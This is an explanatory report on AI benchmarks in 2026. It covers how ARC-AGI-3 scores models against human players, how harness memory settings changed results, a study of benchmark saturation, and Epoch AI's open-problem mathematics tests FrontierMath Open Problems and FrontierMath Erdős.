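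ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people at a test centre in San Francisco. They came from varied backgrounds, and ARC Prize did not choose them for skill at puzzles. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. As on ARC-AGI-1, individual players did much less well. In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished a game called bp35. The private games are harder. The researchers also excluded people who had rushed through the games with little effort, and including them would lower the results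 a little.

### Scoring by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than its predecessors to measuring what Chollet meant by intelligence, because the score depends on how much experience a player needs in a new game. ARC Prize measures this by counting the player's actions, which don't include reasoning, however long it takes.

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes it in *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A model that uses twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5.

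Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a model finishes the first three levels in 20, 25 and 40 actions before getting stuck. It scores 100%, 64% and 25% on those levels. The weighted total is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or about 20%. If the model had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have earned 6/15, or 40%, the most a model can get without finishing level four.

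The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten players on each level. This set a high standard. If that player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 30, a model that needed 30 would have scored 44%. Luck was also a problem, because in at least one level players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible moves.

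In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a model can make up for one poor level in an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. They could add more for a model that finishes most levels, but no model did at the time.

The new baseline still reflects better players than the average person, because the median includes only people who finished the level. For the last level of bp35, the median comes from two of the 14 people who tried the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because 42% of attempts succeeded and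 the rest could earn partial credit.

### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's standard test software gave models no tools and treated all developers' models alike. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7%.

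Those scores all come from the standard harness, so most of the rise must reflect better models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 had turned some games into algebra, for example by working out equations for reflections. Astra went further and kept notes in its own shorthand. For one game, it wrote a planned sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each instruction stands for a coloured mechanism.

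It isn't clear what made the models better. Scale may have contributed, but so may reinforcement learning, including practice on similar games. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes narrow imitation less useful, but a model can still learn general habits, such as trying each key once to see what it does.

The scores from March also understated what models could do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had invited outside researchers to build harnesses. On a version of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it search its past moves with Python code. On bp35 it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a March score of 50.2% across the public games for a similar system from the same team. The teams reported these scores themselves, and the public games are the easier ones. Still, the results show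 that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and choose sensible moves in some games when it could look up what had happened earlier.

### What the standard harness threw away

OpenAI found that the standard harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its past moves and short replies, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 full screens of 4,096 cells each.

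OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the reasoning and, when the record became too long, replaced the older part with a summary, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text. The Decoder quotes Chollet as saying that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if they reported the settings and costs clearly.

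ARC Prize now publishes two scores. One comes from the standard harness and the other from a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own way of managing memory. The difference for GPT-6 Astra was enormous:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
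| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% however much it reasoned. In the standard harness, its score varied widely with reasoning effort, though it did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

### Which score should count against people?

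The provider adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because human players remembered their thoughts and plans from one move to the next. The standard harness also tests how well a model chooses what to write down before it loses the rest of its reasoning, which people never had to do. That skill is useful, and using the same harness for every company makes them easier to compare.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally needs about as few actions as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

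Even in the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and Astra played harder games. But it is well below the median for people who finished each level. So in September, people were clearly ahead only when the comparison used successful players and the standard harness.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Action counts don't measure this difference in cost or anything a model learned before the test.

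Other harnesses help by letting a model check its ideas. Retrodict, an entry on the community leaderboard, records every screen. Before making another move, the model must show that its proposed rule would have predicted the game so far. The record gives the model something to test rules against, as the demonstrations did in the older ARC puzzles. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games in July, at a cost of $654. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in the company's own agent system and 30% without it.

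Code gives models an advantage that the human players didn't have. In a harness that allowed code, Astra wrote a program to find paths through the maze in the game tu93, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Results since September

By November, several companies' models were close to full marks with an adapter:

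| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models, so the test is saturated by that measure, but the standard scores still separate them.

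Smaller and cheaper models were far behind on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. If the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard harness, an adapter might raise them considerably. Even so, these results show that a model can do very well on the grid puzzles without being able to explore an unfamiliar game and remember what it learned.

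A good harness can make up for some of this. Frieder's contest system, which used the same compressed open model for both tests, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs, and consulted them as it played. It never trained on the test games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56% on the private games, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize reports that, for an earlier entry, Tufa Labs credited its gains to better base models and the use of pictures, and found that handmade tools lowered the score.

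ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but not proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its reason is that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize had already said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be such proof. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

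## 2026: what sixty benchmarks show about how long tests last

Experts wrote GPQA at great expense and crowd workers wrote WinoGrande for 40 cents a pair, yet each lasted roughly two years. Two cases can't show whether careful writing makes a test last, especially since the models of 2021 were much weaker than those of 2025. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks to look for a more general answer.

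Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports in which large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba described their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports, had clear scoring rules, used only text and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They then filled gaps by adding others, such as tests in several languages. The final list includes WinoGrande, ARC-AGI, GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its number of items and who wrote them.

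This selection favours successful tests, because a benchmark that people soon abandoned wouldn't appear in five reports. Many benchmarks do disappear quickly. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2022 count in which only 1,935 of 3,765 benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates.

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation only once per benchmark, so they could compare old tests with new ones but couldn't follow each test from its launch until it stopped being useful.

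### An index of saturation

Their index depends on the best score, the fifth-best score and the number of items. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₅ and the test has *n* items, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* is the gap divided by this standard error, and the index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). *S* is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly level and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high".

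Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 85%. The result depends on the size of the test:

| | 200 items | 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size (√*n*) | 14.1 | 141.4 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.4 points | 3.9 points |
| *R* | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| *S* | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The same two scores therefore count as high saturation on a small handmade test and low saturation on a large one.

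The usual formula for a standard error divides the variance by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had almost no measurement error. On the 200-item test, the usual formula would give a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 12.4, and the index would drop from 0.85 to 0.10.

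That choice strongly affects how many benchmarks count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues sorted the index into five bands, from very low to very high. When they used *n* itself, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though most of the others moved just one band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the ranking is more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

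They give five examples:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 |

The best score was 99% on MATH-500 but only about 79% on LiveBench, so Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnant rather than saturated. The index can't be used to tell the two apart, because they define the ceiling as the highest score any model has reached, which means the best model is always at the ceiling.

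### What the comparison found

The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or higher for 14 of those. Because of the problem with ceilings, the 29 include some tests that models were still far from solving.

Akhtar and colleagues had six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate sooner:

| Expected to saturate sooner | Expected to last longer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test data (56) | Private test data (4) | No detectable difference |
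| English only (44) | Several languages (16) | English tests more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or partly synthetic items | Items written by people | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic ones too new to judge |
| Closed answers, such as multiple choice (28) | Open answers (31) | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | Newer and less used tests | Older tests somewhat more saturated; no clear effect of popularity after allowing for age |
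| Items built from templates (14) | Items without templates (46) | No significant difference |

Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant.

Age did better in a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. It and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The model explained 88% of the variation in the index, but some of that fit may be due to chance because the model had 20 coefficients for only 60 benchmarks.

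The result on private test data is weak because it rests on only four private benchmarks. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, the standard error of the saturated share in a group of four is 25 percentage points. Another version of the paper counts eight private benchmarks, which would reduce the standard error only to 18 points. Keeping the data private could help considerably without showing up in a comparison this small.

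### Do larger tests last longer?

The link between test size and saturation is partly built into the index. If two benchmarks have the same top scores, the one with more items always gets the lower index. Size could therefore predict saturation in a regression even if models' scores were no further apart on large tests than on small ones.

Larger tests measure small differences more precisely because their standard errors are smaller, but that isn't evidence that they stay difficult for longer.

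*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring only how widely scores vary among models from the same period. The paper tracks five benchmarks on which scores passed 90% at different times between 2020 and 2025. Its measure has the opposite weakness, because scores on a very small test can vary widely by luck, which makes the test look more informative than it is.

### Do expert-written tests last longer?

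Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps a benchmark resist saturation, but the evidence is limited.

Experts wrote 24 of the benchmarks and crowd workers wrote 18. The crowd-written ones were more saturated, but they were also older on average. Comparing tests of similar ages is fairer, but it leaves only a few benchmarks in each group. The regression included how the items were made, but only age and size consistently predicted saturation.

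Some expert-written tests in the sample were also highly saturated. MATH-500 was one, and GPQA Diamond appears to be another, since the first- and fifth-ranked models scored 87.7% and 82.9% on it. The study's data list Diamond with 564 questions, which gives an index of 0.80, but it has 198, which raises the index to 0.88. Later models still improved on those scores by more than 8 points, so a test with a high index can still measure progress.

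Difficulty may also explain any advantage of expert-written tests. Screening questions against leading models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, gives a test very low starting scores, whoever wrote it. To separate the effects of expertise and difficulty, researchers would have to compare expert-written and crowd-written tests on which models scored equally badly at launch.

### BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI

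Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-written benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Other reports put both near their ceilings.

BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 kinds of reasoning problem, taken from a larger benchmark because they were difficult for models at the time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the latest models scored over 90% on it and that developers had stopped including it in their reports. The paper came out months before Akhtar and colleagues finished collecting their data, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement.

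Kazemi and colleagues also found that some problems were easier than they looked. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers. In a task on identifying shapes from drawing instructions, a model could answer "triangle" whenever it saw three commands to draw a line. The experts who wrote the tasks had missed these shortcuts, as experts had with some Winograd schemas.

The choice of leaderboard may be part of the explanation. The code published with the study, EvalEval Coalition's *Benchmark Saturation*, tracks BIG-Bench Hard using a Hugging Face leaderboard for open models. If the index used the same leaderboard, it left out the best commercial models.

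The index can also be low when scores are close to the ceiling. Suppose the best model scores 99.5% on a test of 2,500 items and the fifth-best scores 95%. The index is 0.15, so the test counts as having low saturation, although the best model can gain at most 0.5 percentage points. The test can still rank the weaker models, but it can't show whether the next model is better than the current leader.

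For ARC-AGI, the saturation label depends on the version and the date. Vahdati and colleagues list scores of over 96%, 93.0% and 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 as of February 2026. Akhtar and colleagues tried a variant of their index that uses the third-best model instead of the fifth. If those three scores came from the leading models, the variant gives 0.78 for the 100 semi-private tasks, which counts as high saturation, but 0.46 with all 1,000 tasks as the test size. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI*, a database page covering the public evaluation tasks of the first two versions, marks the benchmark as saturated.

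Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI as one benchmark but cite papers on both versions, so they may mean ARC-AGI-2. Models were still far from the ceiling on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. But by November it had been public for only eight months, which is hardly long exposure, and models passed 95% within another year. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough.

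Without these two examples, the case for expert curation rests mainly on a comparison of small groups of benchmarks that differ in age. The study doesn't establish that experts write tests that last longer, although they may well do so.

### Counting the tests that models have passed

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) used a simpler definition. It covered 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported scores, and counted a benchmark as solved if any of the companies' models had reached 80%. By that standard, 27 of the 52 were solved.

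Deveci and Ataman's share of 52% is close to Akhtar and colleagues' 48%, but the two studies measure different things. LiveBench was one of the most saturated benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues' index, yet its best score of about 79% would fall just short of Deveci and Ataman's threshold. Conversely, a test can count as solved by that threshold while still clearly separating the leading models.

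Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024. Only two were older, and both used video. Scores had reached 80% on nearly all the older tests on the list.

This pattern doesn't by itself show that models are solving tests faster. Models have had less time to solve newer tests, and developers have little reason to adopt a test their models already pass. Deveci and Ataman also found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their scores are high. After 2023, the three companies adopted no new tests of common sense or reading comprehension, the skills Winograd schemas were supposed to measure.

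### Ceilings below 100%

The index can show where models no longer differ much in score even though the best scores are well below full marks, which the headline count obscures. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied it to tests of mathematics, programming, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had best scores close to 100%. Most of the writing tests had best scores well below that, and all but one were highly saturated.

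Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. He defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the desired output *Y*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the input *X* removes. If a grader wants one of four equally likely endings to a story, there are 2 bits of uncertainty. Instructions that rule out two endings supply 1 bit, so the ceiling is 1/2. A larger model would still have to guess between the remaining two.

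Added context can sometimes supply missing information, such as a fact that a model could look up or a detail that a programmer left out of a request. But Majumdar argues that if the right answer depends on the grader's taste, no amount of context will remove the uncertainty completely.

Mathematics problems and handmade puzzles shouldn't have this kind of ceiling, because the question is meant to determine the answer. Scores on them can still stop below 100% if the answer key contains errors, as it does on Humanity's Last Exam. Ambiguous questions and bad grading could produce the same pattern of scores, so Majumdar's comparison supports his explanation but doesn't prove it.

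### The cost of telling models apart

Tests with expensive items are usually small, and small tests are bad at separating models with similar scores. The table estimates how many items a test needs for a gap between two models to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors. It uses the ordinary standard error, based on *n*. The prices per item are the $30 assumed earlier for a handmade item, GPQA's average of $220 and the $7,500 that Epoch AI offered for a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem.

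| Scores of the two models | Items needed | At $30 | At $220 | At $7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 20 | $600 | $4,400 | $150,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 335 | $10,050 | $73,700 | $2.5 million |
| 98% and 97% | 1,871 | $56,130 | $411,620 | $14.0 million |

Twenty problems can be enough to distinguish models that are far apart, so a small, very difficult test can be useful when it first comes out. It becomes much less useful once several models do well. Adding problems at that stage takes a lot of work, and it helps measure the remaining differences but doesn't make the test harder.

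Researchers can use fewer items if they compare two models' answers item by item. The table treats the two scores as independent, but both models are tested on the same items and often fail the same ones. Suppose the 90% model alone solves 7% of the items and the 85% model alone solves another 2%. The models then differ on 9% of the items, and 135 items are enough instead of 335.

This method needs each model's result on every item, but a leaderboard may show only the totals. Stanford AIMS Lab has published such results for 80 AI systems on 526 ARC items. For a test whose questions are hard to write, releasing these results would improve precision with much less work than more than doubling the number of questions. Owners of private tests could do this too, by numbering the items without revealing them.

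Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers to use more items, replace some of them regularly, publish margins of error, and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI instead argues for smaller tests that take less time to build. In a podcast, he suggested first trying a few of the hardest items on current models. If the models solve them, the makers can drop the project before spending months on it.

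The two recommendations suit different purposes. A developer choosing between two similar models needs a large test, or at least item-by-item results. A researcher checking whether any model can do a certain kind of task may need only a few good examples. Burnham pointed out that people learn something new even from a test that models solve on the day of its release.

He was also less worried about rising costs than the podcast's host, who mentioned benchmarks that cost millions of dollars. Burnham suggested comparing such budgets with AI companies' revenue. Even with enough money, though, benchmarks take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski guessed that AI tools had doubled his own speed in building benchmarks.

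Adamczewski had tried to get around this with a benchmark called MirrorCode. A model receives a program's documentation and a runnable copy, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The original program supplies the correct outputs, so nobody has to write an answer key. Test makers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, from about ten lines of code to tens of millions. Even so, models had solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

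## 2026: open problems with automatic checkers

MirrorCode didn't need a hand-written answer key because an existing program supplied the correct outputs. A test can also do without a key by asking questions that nobody has answered yet, provided a program can check a proposed answer. Epoch AI released two mathematics tests of this kind in 2026, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős.

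Greg Burnham argued for such tests that May in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In his view, a new reasoning test had to give up at least one of the four properties in the table. Giving up any of them left plenty of room for new tests, though they would take more time and money to make.

| Property given up | Some of Burnham's examples |
|---|---|
| Text only | Finding the step in an IKEA manual that first uses each part (top models scored about 40%) |
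| Short tasks | Long runs of card games; writing a C compiler as good as the ones people use |
| Easy grading | Winning a short-story contest or a best-paper award |
| Expert superiority | Unsolved mathematics; making existing programs run faster |

Tests that didn't use text didn't always last much longer. Burnham suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game tests might belong in the first row, but within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release, a model using its developer's own memory system scored close to full marks. Unsolved problems have no human score for models to overtake.

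### Finding a problem that a program can check

The pilot version of Open Problems came out in January 2026 with 14 problems, and Epoch had expanded the set to 50 by the end of July. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Mathematicians had looked for such a grid without success.

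Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels of interest. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" is one a strong researcher would be happy to produce as typical work. A "major advance" would get attention across a broad area such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians.

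The people who propose problems also write the checkers. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems, and that AI systems weren't much help with this. Most open problems don't qualify, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. In the commentary in *About FrontierMath*, Dan Romik of the editorial board gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A program could check a counterexample to it, but the format has no way to check a proof. The format therefore couldn't have included the proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude models in November, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes.

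Nobody can be sure that every problem here has an answer, as the makers of an ordinary test can, because the object a problem asks for may not exist or may be too large to check. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 of the 50, can't be solved as stated. A model's failure on any one problem is therefore weak evidence about its ability. The mathematician Daniel Litt, also on the board, points out that nobody will know when the test is saturated.

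The problems have no real human baseline either. For the pilot, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asked contributors how long the most capable mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks for some problems to 3–10 years for others, and they warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

Epoch tests the checkers on similar problems with known solutions, but this hasn't caught every fault. In July it removed two problems because their checkers might not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One asked for an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a knot, and had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough. In September Epoch removed another problem because the counterexample required might be too large for the checker.

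### How GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem

AI first solved one of the problems in March 2026. It concerns hypergraphs, which are sets of points with groups marked among them. Groups can be any size and can overlap, but every point must be in at least one. The aim is to use as many points as possible while ensuring that, whichever groups one picks, no more than *n* points are in exactly one of them.

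Three points are enough to illustrate a limit of 2. Let the groups be {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Either group alone gives a count of 2. Both together also give 2, because point 2 is in both and so isn't counted. The groups use all three points, but the count never exceeds the limit.

Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* traces the problem to a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. They knew how to build hypergraphs with *k*ₙ points, where *k*₁ = 1 and

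*k*ₙ = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + *k*₍⌊*n*/2⌋₎ + *k*₍⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋₎

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The formula gives 3 points for a limit of 2, and 43 for a limit of 15. Brian and Larson believed that larger hypergraphs were possible but couldn't find a general way to build them.

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* includes the instructions given to models. A model must write a Python function that takes *n* and returns a hypergraph. The hypergraph must beat *k*ₙ by some constant factor, and this improvement must already hold at *n* = 15, so the hypergraph for that case needs at least 44 points. For any *n* up to 100, the function must finish within ten minutes on an ordinary laptop.

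The checker has to confirm that no choice of groups breaks the limit. In the three-point example it could try all three choices, but each extra group doubles the number of choices, so large hypergraphs need a faster method. Checkers can also only test specific values of *n*. Success on those is strong evidence that the function works in general, but not proof.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether the model's approach would work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The new construction is close to the largest size that he and Larson had shown to be possible. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* later gave a computer-checked proof of the improvement.

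Epoch then ran other models four times each on the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while three slightly older models never did. Four failures are too few to show that a particular model can't solve the problem, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all four attempts in 32% of cases. But if all three older models had been that good, the chance of all twelve attempts failing would have been only 3%.

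### A test that shrinks as models improve

Epoch retires each problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. Models from different dates therefore face different sets, and Epoch reports no percentage scores. By mid-September 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve at least three of the problems: the hypergraph problem, the Hadamard matrix and a "major advance" problem, which was to find a polynomial with the symmetry known as M23.

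Credit was hard to assign. One of the researchers who solved the M23 problem said the human and AI reasoning probably couldn't be clearly separated. Another said that some of the most important decisions were clearly human judgements. Epoch AI relied on both statements when it first marked the problem as solved by humans. It provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which came from three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and advised anyone who needs to classify solutions as either human or AI to count these as AI.

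Epoch also removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark after an AI had solved it, saying that the problem had never been notable enough, regardless of the solution's quality. This fits the rules, since a conjecture from 2019 can't meet the ten-year requirement. But the pilot was supposed to record how interesting each problem was before any AI solved it, so that nobody could play down a success afterwards. Epoch had already dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution that March, saying that no solution to it would be publishable by itself. The remaining results would be more convincing if Epoch fixed each problem's notability grade before release.

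### Sixty-eight conjectures in Lean

FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September, can include general statements because models submit their proofs in Lean, a programming language that spells out proofs in enough detail for a small program to check every step. The same software checks every problem, so nobody has to write a separate checker for each. Models may either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a valid problem.

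The problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each conjecture had to be one whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom admits that the choice reflects his own taste, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics.

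Each of five AI systems had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), while two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Two successes out of 68 would normally be too few to show that one model is better than another. But Astra solved the same two conjectures every time in further attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With more attempts, and often more money, it solved three others:

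| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and may be the oldest open problem Erdős posed. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest member must always stay above some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had reduced it to about 22% before Astra showed that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small by taking *n* large enough.

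Astra found that answer during the official run, but it didn't count towards the 3%. Its prices weren't public yet, so the software had used an older model's lower prices and let Astra spend more than $300. The budget also had to cover writing the proof in Lean, which can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem. Writing that solution in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. The 3% is therefore a low estimate of Astra's mathematical ability.

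By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from results that OpenAI had released on 6 October and attributed to an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The total doesn't measure that model's performance, because it combines everyone's work and the attempts had no common budget.

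A quarter of the conjectures had been resolved within about two months. Epoch plans to keep using the full set at first, but it can leave out problems solved before a new model's training cutoff. That would keep comparisons fair but shrink the set. With 51 problems left, each is worth about 2 percentage points.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is the one mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, a model could disprove the Lean version by showing that 2 isn't the sum of two primes. The proof would be correct, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

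The checking software used for FrontierMath Erdős accepts a proof only if the statement and all its definitions are identical to a trusted copy, so a model can't swap in an easier statement or change the definitions. But if the trusted copy is wrong, the software will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

Some original problems are also ambiguous. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems in Lean, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine Lean statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously solved four of them. The answer to a fifth depended on the meaning of "density". The agent had disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and a third was still open. For the other two, it had settled only some parts or a variant.

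Google DeepMind's open-source library supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch warned that errors might remain, but most of the conjectures fit in a sentence or two, so they are much easier to check than a long proof. Bloom has also studied Astra's five solutions and summarized their main ideas, so none of the solutions is likely to depend on a trivial slip like the one with Goldbach's conjecture.

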